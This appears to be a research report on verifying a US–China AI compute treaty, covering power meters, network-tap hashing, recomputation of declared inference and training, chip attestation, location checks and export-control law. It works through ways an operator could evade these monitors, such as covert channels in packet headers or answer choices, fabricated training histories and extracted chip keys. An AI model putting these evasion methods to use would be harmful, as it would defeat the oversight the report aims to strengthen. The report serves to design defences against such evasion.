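Both plausible figures include the chip's overhead, such as the power it draws when idle. The time left over from declared work also limits how much work can be hidden. Taking both into account, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the theoretical worst case, the hidden work could be as much as 116 percent of the chip's capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip runs faster at lower precision. In experiments, they hid 41 percent.

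The bound falls to 5.9 percent if the verifier can re-run the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and can make favorable assumptions about the hidden work. No deployable method for checking the clock speed exists yet. If the same percentage applied to a whole site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would still allow a month-long banned run.

### What nobody has shown yet

The studies cover much smaller systems than the ones a treaty would have to monitor.

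| Study | Chips measured together | Largest model trained | Did the disguise exploit knowledge of the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to 8 | 70 billion parameters | Yes, in the hardest tests |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 | 21 billion | No |
| Kimpson | 1 | 168 million | No |
| Kimpson and colleagues, building meter | None, simulated power | None at building scale | Partly, from a fixed set of disguises |

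A frontier training run uses many chips, so the rhythm in its power use should be stronger and easier to detect, but other activity behind the same meter may hide it. None of the experiments used Huawei's or Google's chips, which an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover. The experiments also mostly compared distinct jobs, whereas reinforcement learning increasingly mixes training and inference.

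The hardest problem to solve is an operator who keeps adapting. Rahman and Tajdari had their lowest detection rates when they gave their evader the most realistic chance to adapt. A state could spend months refining a disguise on its own chips and would need to use it only once.

Researchers are preparing some of the missing experiments. Rahman's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a project to repeat the tests with outside sensors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but as of October 2026 they did not have the equipment.

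## Can declared work be checked without revealing secrets?

Declared inference can probably be checked without revealing secrets, although nobody has yet built a complete system for doing so. In the leading design, the verifier confirms that the operator's records are true without reading the model, the training data or customers' messages. Researchers have tested some parts of the design separately. Methods for checking training are less developed.

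Such a check would help the verifier account for the chips' work, which power meters do poorly, while exposing fewer secrets than whole-lab inspection.

### The design, step by step

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, keeps the collection of evidence separate from its evaluation:

1. The operator declares each workload, including the model, the software and the chips.
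2. Network taps, which are devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable, cover every link into and out of the cluster. They send the verifier a fingerprint of the data, and both sides note the time.
3. The operator stores the data itself.
4. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data into a sealed facility that both sides have checked.
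5. Computers in the facility repeat the calculation and report only whether the result matches.

Suppose an operator declares that a large model answered a million customers' questions, when a smaller model answered them and the operator used the saved chip time to train a forbidden model. The answers have already left the data center, and the verifier holds their fingerprints. If the verifier picks one to check, the sealed facility reruns the question on the large model, gets a different answer, and reports a mismatch.

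Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include re-running declared work. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar combination of simple monitoring devices and a data center that both sides have verified.

### How the fingerprints work

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from data. The common SHA-256 hash is always 32 bytes, whether the data is one word or a whole library. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the data, or to find other data with the same hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the operator can't replace the record with a more innocent one, because the new record's hash wouldn't match.

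Very short messages are an exception, because the verifier could guess them. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if every hash covered one token, the verifier could hash them all and find the match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. It recommends putting at least ten tokens into each message, or hashing many messages together.

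### The gateway device

A June 2026 paper describes a device that would sit where the data center connects to the outside world. The device has to do more than calculate hashes, because an operator can hide information in the way it sends data. Each packet has a header with fields that the sender can choose, such as a port number. If port 5000 stands for a zero and port 5001 for a one, a sender making 1,000 connections a second can pass on about 10 megabytes a day without altering any message.

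The device handles each packet as follows:

1. It overwrites the free fields in the header with random values. Each side contributes a secret number to these values and commits to it before seeing the other's, so neither side controls the result.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries almost no information.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fiber.

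Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left the building. The verifier uses splitters the same way to check the operator's parts of the device.

The storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens per second, each in its own message of about 200 bytes. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require roughly €22.5 million of hard drives. They estimate that this is less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Packing several tokens into each message would greatly reduce the storage cost.

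No hardware prototype exists. The paper's simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to record trades, so the remaining work is mostly to combine known parts and test whether a determined attacker can defeat them. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

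The gateway also can check only the data that leaves the cluster, not the calculations inside. An operator could train a forbidden model there and would be caught only when it tried to take the model out or use it to answer customers. It could also smuggle out small results, for example by cutting some answers short, blaming hardware failures, and encoding a message in where the answers stop. At normal failure rates, a site with 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day this way. This is far too slow for sending a model, but a one-page description of a better training method would take about two weeks.

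A much larger leak could come from the answers. If the facility accepts answers that match only approximately, the operator can encode hidden data by choosing among the acceptable ones. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits per token. At 400 million tokens per second, the operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, and every sampled record would still pass. The defense is to require an exact match, which is difficult in practice.

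### Why honest results may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers by splitting them into groups. The grouping depends on the type of chip, the software, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. An honest operator and verifier can therefore get slightly different results from the same model and question.

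Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also from June, found that these differences are mostly predictable. Tests on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary, unmodified software gave identical results down to the last bit if five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights, in the format in use
- the way the operator splits the model between chips
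- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while a model is running, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software lets parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Operators can avoid this software.

A verifier might not want to rely on chips from the other side's supplier to check declared work, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In most tests, it reproduced the calculations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, bit for bit. But with inputs of only 100 tokens on an H100, 38 percent of the values in one step differed because Nvidia's software had switched to a method whose details are secret. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights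 for each token and include most frontier models. It also does not cover Google's or Huawei's chips.

Exact matching can also reveal some kinds of cheating. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the larger batch usually changes the rounding of the declared answers. But this works only if the verifier uses the same type of chip or imitates it exactly. When Cankaya repeated work from an A100 on an H100 without the imitation program, the difference between the chips hid the effect of batch size. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size often did not affect the results of processing the prompt. DeepSeek has published software whose results never depend on batch size, which makes matching easier but removes this way of detecting added requests. An agreement might have to specify which software operators may use.

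### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A verifier must check 459 records to be 99 percent sure of catching an operator who falsifies 1 percent of them, or 4,603 if only 0.1 percent are false. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a billion records need about as many checks as a million.

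The table applies the formula to an operator who spreads a forbidden run over a month and hides it behind false inference records.

| Hidden run | Size of the site (H100-equivalents) | Share of records that is false | Checks for 95 percent confidence | Checks for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's training cap) | 10,000 | 4% | 74 | 113 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's training cap) | 100,000 | 0.4% | 748 | 1,149 |
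| 10²³ FLOP (MIRI's post-training cap) | 100,000 | 0.04% | 7,488 | 11,511 |

These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on three assumptions, and an operator would try to break each of them.

**The verifier has to check that the records are complete.** The gateway stops the operator from deleting the record of an answer that has left the building, but work that sends nothing out leaves no record. The verifier therefore has to compare the chip time that the declared work needs with the chip time available. An operator can distort this comparison by exaggerating the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could report the same job several times, add calculations to the declared code that the chips never perform, or declare answers that can be predicted with less computation. All of these records could pass recomputation. The verifier can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate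 results as well as answers, but Baker and colleagues consider the calculations that were never performed harder to detect.

**The verifier picks records at random.** The operator must hand over the hashes before it can know which records will be picked. Records that account for more chip time must also be more likely to be picked. Otherwise, an operator could put a whole training run into one large record and hope that the verifier didn't pick it.

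The figure of 4,603 checks assumes that the test detects every false record. If it detects only half of them, the verifier needs about twice as many checks, or roughly 9,200. The test may also reject honest records by mistake. If it does so once in every 10,000 records, an honest operator has a 37 percent chance of facing at least one false alarm in 4,603 checks.

### The cost of repeating inference

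Recomputing a sample takes surprisingly little hardware. A model does about two FLOP per active weight for every token. Cankaya takes 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token:

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do this in under three hours. About 30 ordinary processors running the imitation program would need a day, or longer if the program is slower than Cankaya assumes.

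Cankaya calculates that these 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1 percent of the records. That looks too optimistic, because the requests come from only 50 batches of 64. If the operator falsified whole batches, the verifier would in effect have made only 50 random draws, with a 5 percent chance of catching the operator. Checking 3,200 whole batches would restore the 96 percent chance but take 64 times as much computation. That is about 170 hours on one H100, which is still very little for a site with 100,000 of them.

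### Checking a training run

Training is harder to repeat because each step starts from the result of the one before, so small rounding differences build up over the run. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that running the same training procedure twice on the same machines produces different weights. Cankaya's exact matching covers only inference.

The usual proposal is to repeat short stretches of training. The operator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training, and the verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints. The sealed facility starts from the earlier one, repeats the declared steps with the declared data, and compares the result with the later one. Scher and Thiergart think this could verify nearly every property of a training run, including the data and the model's design.

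How much the verifier has to recompute depends on how often the operator saves the model. Suppose 1 percent of the stretches are false in the earlier example of a declared run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the run has 1,000 stretches, the verifier has to repeat about 370 of them, more than a third of the run, to have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one false stretch. With 100,000 stretches, the verifier has to repeat only 459, less than half a percent of the run, but the operator has to store 100 times as many checkpoints.

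Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of sampling for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026). Their system, AFTUNE, divides the run into blocks by model layer and training step, so that a small protected computer can check one block at a time. On two open language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, recording the evidence made training 11 to 36 percent slower, and checking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes. The evidence for 2,048 training examples filled 131 to 304 gigabytes. At that rate, a million examples would fill 64 to 148 terabytes.

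AI companies would be reluctant to accept a slowdown of this size, although larger blocks reduced it. Jin and colleagues also designed AFTUNE for customers who distrust a cloud company, so the check runs in a protected area of the cloud company's processor. A rival state would have little reason to trust that processor. Because AFTUNE accepts small numerical differences, a cheater could hide some changes within them. For inference in a common 16-bit format, the differences were too large for the check to give much assurance.

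Exact matching may be possible for training too. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic machines, which always gave the same result for the same calculation. Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer deterministic methods because they make training more stable. But nobody has shown that an outside verifier can repeat part of a frontier training run bit for bit.

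Even a perfect match shows only that the declared steps lead to the declared result. The operator may never have taken those steps. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to invent a training history:

- **Joining different runs.** The operator presents parts of separate runs as one. Only the steps at the joins are false, so a random sample will probably miss them. The verifier needs a cheap test that it can apply to every step, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.
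- **Choosing the data to fit.** The operator selects or arranges training examples so that they lead to weights it already has. Making the operator train on the data in a random order prevents any trick that needs a particular order.
- **Hiding the answer in the code.** The declared program looks like training but copies finished weights out of the data. Someone, or another AI model, has to examine the program.

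The random order causes problems for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training, so this gap is serious. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but few experiments have tested defenses against invented training histories.

### Inside the sealed facility

To repeat a calculation, the facility needs the operator's model, and often its code and customers' messages, all of which must stay secret. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and runs the computers so that the operator can't fake the result. The operator controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and unapproved cables, and checks that nobody carries out a storage device.

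Cankaya would put the facility inside the operator's own site, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Several computers from different sources would repeat the work and compare their results, because neither side can be sure the other's chips contain no hidden functions. The facility's operators would then wipe the memory. Harack and colleagues also consider a neutral data center, which would be easier for a verifier to secure but would require the operator to send its model abroad.

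Restricting the output of the verifier's computers limits how much they can leak if they are malicious. If each check produces only "match" or "no match", 4,603 checks can reveal at most 4,603 bits, or about 575 bytes. That is far too little to steal a terabyte of model weights but enough to leak several encryption keys, so the operator should keep keys that are still in use out of the facility.

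Cryptography might eventually make the building unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without showing the inputs. Jin and colleagues cite a system that adds as much as 15 minutes to the time a model with 13 billion weights takes to produce a single token. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on auditing AI training, describes current proof systems as requiring too much computation for routine training of large models. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they improve.

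### Unrecorded links and new targets

The gateway is useful only if all data passes through it. Data could bypass it through an extra fiber, a radio transmitter, the power line or a technician carrying a hard drive. Cankaya and colleagues rely on guards, cameras and sensors to prevent this. An operator could also hide instructions in incoming customer requests, because customers can write whatever they like.

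More taps inside the data center would help because they could record the traffic between chips that training depends on. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center, and taps on the internal links about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The internal links carry so much data that the taps could record only random samples. According to Baker and colleagues, a single tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds.

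The shortest links are the hardest to monitor. Chips in the same rack often exchange data through copper cables, and the verifier can't split an electrical signal the way it splits light. Tapping copper would require changes by the manufacturers and at least a year of preparation. Until then, the chips in one rack could train together unobserved. Nvidia sells racks of 72 Blackwell chips, with about the combined capacity of 180 H100s. One such rack could reach MIRI's post-training cap in under a week, though the operator would still have to get the result past the taps on longer links.

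The monitoring equipment would attract hackers. The gateway would usually sit where it handles customers' messages after the data center has removed their outer encryption, so anyone who took control of it could read them. Cankaya would keep the taps simple enough for both sides to inspect, and would let the operator see everything they send out. A malicious verifier would then also need a hidden way to get the data out. An operator who wanted to cheat would have to make the taps produce believable false hashes, because switching them off would immediately raise an alarm. But a state could practice either attack in private on a copy of the system until it worked.

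The need to store records is another weakness. Companies that now promise to delete some customers' messages immediately would have to keep them until the verifier finished sampling. Baker and colleagues suggest storing messages for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own copies, and exempting small customers. Exemptions would leave gaps in the records, and a short storage period would give the verifier less time to follow up a suspicion.

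## Could the chips report on themselves?

AI chips can already identify themselves and sign statements about their software, and the time they take to reply to a message shows roughly where they are. Nobody has built a working chip that keeps a tamper-resistant count of its calculations or stops without a licence. Such chips could monitor small sites that satellites miss and inspectors have no time to visit. But under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would have to trust reports from chips that the other side designed, holds, or both.

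*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how close each mechanism is to use. "Near-term" means that it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | What it gives the verifier | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statements (attestation) | Which chip is answering, and what software it started with | Near-term, but resisting a state needs research |
| Location checks | The greatest distance the chip can be from a known point | Near-term in software |
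| Usage meters | How many FLOP the chip has done | Needs research |
| Renewable licences | The power to stop the chip by withholding renewal | Needs research |
| Limits on links | A cap on how many chips can train together | Speculative as a chip feature |

### Identity and software

For attestation, the manufacturer puts a different secret key into each chip. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a hash of its software and a signature that only its own key can produce. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old answer.

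A fake server, such as the replicas alleged in the Megaspeed case, can't produce this signature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests reading serial numbers as a quick first check, then requesting a signed statement from powered-on chips.

Attestation gives less information about what a chip is calculating. An H100 checks at startup that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, carries Nvidia's signature. A protected mode can also confirm which program the chip is running. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this protection did not yet extend to jobs spread over several chips, so it could not cover any frontier training run.

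### Location

The verifier can also time the chip's reply. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

Suppose an operator says a chip is in Singapore, and a trusted "landmark" server there gets a reply from it 4 milliseconds after sending a message. The chip can be at most 600 kilometers from the server. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 30 milliseconds.

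A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Beijing, or in Singapore on a congested network. The verifier needs a landmark close enough to get a fast reply, and a reason to investigate if no fast reply comes.

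Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also list ways to cheat. An operator with a private fiber line can make a chip seem nearer than it is if the verifier's estimate assumes ordinary internet delays. Whoever controls a landmark server can falsify the times. An operator who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in another machine in Singapore and move the chip anywhere. The method also can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse, because it works only when they are switched on and connected.

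Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that chips can be located to within about 20 miles at best. That is good enough for export controls, which usually depend on what country a chip is in, but not for a slowdown agreement, which depends on what building it is in. A state could move chips from a registered data center to an unregistered one across town, and their reply times might look the same.

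### Meters, licences and links

The H100 already counts its operations and the data passing over its links, but these counters are meant for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the firmware. A more secure design by the researcher James Petrie would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use up to about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, blocks this small probably lack room for defenses against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

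Even a perfect meter of the chips' total computing can't show whether they were used for training or inference. The total becomes useful when the verifier can also check how much computing the declared work needed.

Licences would use the meter to limit how much a chip can compute. Each licence allows a set number of calculations, and the chip stops when it has used them up unless a new licence arrives. In a version RAND describes, the chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed instead of stopping. Intel already uses a similar principle commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Under a treaty, a licence could require signatures from several governments, although nobody has built a prototype of such joint control.

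The length of the licence matters if a state decides to leave the agreement. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can reach MIRI's training cap in 28 hours, so a week-long licence would allow six banned runs. Preventing even one would require renewing licences at least daily, and every few hours at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A network failure could then shut down everything running at the site, including a hospital's AI service.

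Chips could also limit their own links. In the "fixed set" design, a chip exchanges data quickly only with an approved group of other chips. This would have the same effect as the slow cabling that inspectors could install. One proposal would limit traffic outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second, which looks too high for a strict agreement. At that speed, the training run in the earlier cabling example would take 23 days instead of more than six years.

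### From Shavit's snapshots to separate processors

Much of this work goes back to a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind language model. Shavit wanted to find out what a chip had been training, and proposed the following procedure:

1. The chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights and calculates its hash.
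2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. Inspectors later pick some chips and read their logs.
4. The operator has to produce a training record that accounts for each hash, and a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of it.

A secret training run would leave hashes that don't match any declared run, so a random sample of snapshots could expose it. The snapshots would also cover work that sends no data out of the building, which a monitor at the data center's outer connection can't detect. During pure inference the weights don't change, so a series of identical hashes would be evidence that the chip wasn't training.

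The scheme has two weak points. It relies on firmware in a chip that the operator holds. It also relies on a way to prove that a training record is genuine, which Shavit left to future work. Baker and colleagues have since described several ways to fabricate such a record.

Later proposals keep the neutral cluster, now the sealed facility for repeating declared work, but no longer rely on the chip's firmware to collect evidence. Some use network taps. Others use FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design that puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything connected to it, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could count FLOP, record hashes of the training data, and help prove that the chip did not do certain forbidden work. It might also slow the chip down, because all the chip's traffic would pass through it, and nobody has published a measurement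 of the slowdown. FlexHEG's designers expect early versions to compromise on security. They also think fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

### Products and laws in 2026

Location checking has advanced furthest because the United States wants to stop chip smuggling. Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100 chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia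 will also check sites in person, but it has not given a start date.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold, and that it estimates their locations partly from communication delays.

Congress may require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a mechanism for verifying location. The committee's later text would require reliable evidence of whether chips have been diverted, and periodic inspections would count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With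 the Chip Security Act*, rightly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

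CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* takes a position between the two. It finds that location checks based on reply times would be affordable and produce useful leads, but that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining the checks with physical inspections and having a trusted third party run the servers.

The annual defense bill, whose text House Republicans released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the bill.

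Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that an AI agreement could use later. The test would be partial because the Chip Security Act applies to chips abroad, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where China would want it checked. The act also leaves out licences and remote control. According to *The Chip Security Act* from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, the text explicitly does not require a "kill switch" or a lock that disables chips outside an approved area. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

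### Trusting a rival's chip

Nvidia has promised that its chips contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A Chinese inspector would have no way to confirm this for a chip with 80 billion transistors, and an American inspector would have the same difficulty with Huawei's chips. A manufacturer could also keep a copy of every chip's secret key and use the copies to sign false statements for its own government.

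An American company designed the Nvidia chips in China and Chinese companies hold them, so neither country has both the designer's and the holder's opportunities to cheat. A verifier would not have this advantage with most chips under an agreement, because American companies design and hold the chips in American data centers, and Chinese companies increasingly do the same in China.

MIRI warns that current chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker who physically possesses them from extracting a key and using it to fake a location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a state could do this to individual chips in a specialized laboratory, but that attacking thousands this way is economically implausible. It treats a backdoor added during design or manufacture as the more serious danger because one change affects a whole production run.

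The cost of attacking chips one by one offers good protection under a high compute cap, because a cheater would need to attack tens of thousands of them. It offers much less under MIRI's draft treaty, because a state could afford to attack the hundred chips that would be enough for a banned post-training run.

To address the problem of trust, both sides could examine the design. This would be very hard for an entire AI chip, but a guarantee processor is much simpler, and designs for its security parts are already public. The finished chips also have to match the design, which inspectors could check by cutting open a random sample. If 1 percent of the chips contained an alteration that inspectors could recognize, a sample of 300 would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At $25,000 per H100, the sample would cost $7.5 million. A sample of that size would probably miss an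 alteration made to only a few hundred chips out of a million.

A tamper-evident enclosure would guard against the chip's holder by erasing the chip's keys or permanently disabling the chip if someone broke in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a breakable enclosure would be enough if an attack left traces that inspectors could find, as with the seals at nuclear sites, though inspectors would still have to visit.

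The third reply is to use separate monitoring devices in the data center instead of relying on the AI chip, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Power sensors and network taps are simple enough for each side to inspect, and they work with any manufacturer's chips. This looks like the better choice for an agreement between rivals in the near term. Its main disadvantage is that someone has to install and guard the equipment at every site, work that self-reporting chips were supposed to avoid.

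### Chips already in use

New security features don't help with the millions of chips already sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that usage meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Some older chips could still report their location. The H100 has the necessary keys, so a firmware update might be enough. For rented chips that can't sign statements, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes recognizing each chip by measurable physical differences and combining this fingerprint with reply times. But this method requires the chip's host to cooperate.

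Adding a guarantee processor to existing chips would be more ambitious. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed this kind of device among those without a working prototype.

Chips that can't be adapted would need older methods, such as seals, cameras and visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another method for export controls. An official picks serial numbers at random, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more would cause little disruption. Under a treaty, the chips could go to a joint inspection office, and the short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from a distant hidden site in time.

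An agreement that restricted chip production, as MIRI's draft allows, would delay the replacement of these older chips. They would then remain a large part of the world's stock as long as they kept working.

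## What AI progress would data center monitoring miss?

Data center monitoring would miss most of the progress that comes from better methods rather than larger training runs. Developers can reach the same capability with less compute, spread training over sites too small to register, or improve a model largely by running it. AI systems can also do research using only inference and small experiments, which MIRI's draft treaty mostly leaves unmonitored. A verifier could confirm that every party had stayed within a compute limit while AI capabilities kept rising. Researchers disagree about how fast they would rise, because many gains from better methods still depend on compute.

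### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If the amount falls by a factor of r each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ r^t

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. A developer could then train it in the same amount of time with one twenty-seventh as many chips.

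Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold rate in 2024 for pre-training alone. Ho now thinks progress is faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives Ho's best guess as tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) assumes that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is about 6.3-fold a year. The highest serious estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate measures how quickly other developers match a capability that some model has already reached, and it depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

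| Yearly reduction in compute | 10²⁶ FLOP run after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6.3-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The estimates vary so much because companies seldom publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. Comparing two models released close together can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, this implies a 244-million-fold improvement, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against reading such gaps as algorithmic progress. Comparisons over longer periods are more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far better on a test of general knowledge.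 Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold improvement each year.

The strongest argument for compute caps is that many improvements make a big difference only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from the Transformer and later improvements would be more than 20,000-fold. On this view, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and a cap would stop developers from getting the gains that appear only above it. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

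*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. In this version, if compute stops growing, capabilities eventually stop improving too. The paper also notes that developers who can't use more compute might get around this limit by looking for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do.

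Recent experience also suggests that a cap would slow progress without stopping it. Ho notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale. Developers now filter their training text heavily, have other models write some of it, and spend billions of dollars on data. A monitor who measures FLOP can't tell how good the data in a training run is.

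### Training spread over many sites

Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step. Training a model of DeepSeek V3's size this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them.

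Several groups have trained sizeable models with such methods. The one with the most weights, 72 billion, is Covenant-72B, which participants trained over the internet. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), a post by a blockchain company, reports that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

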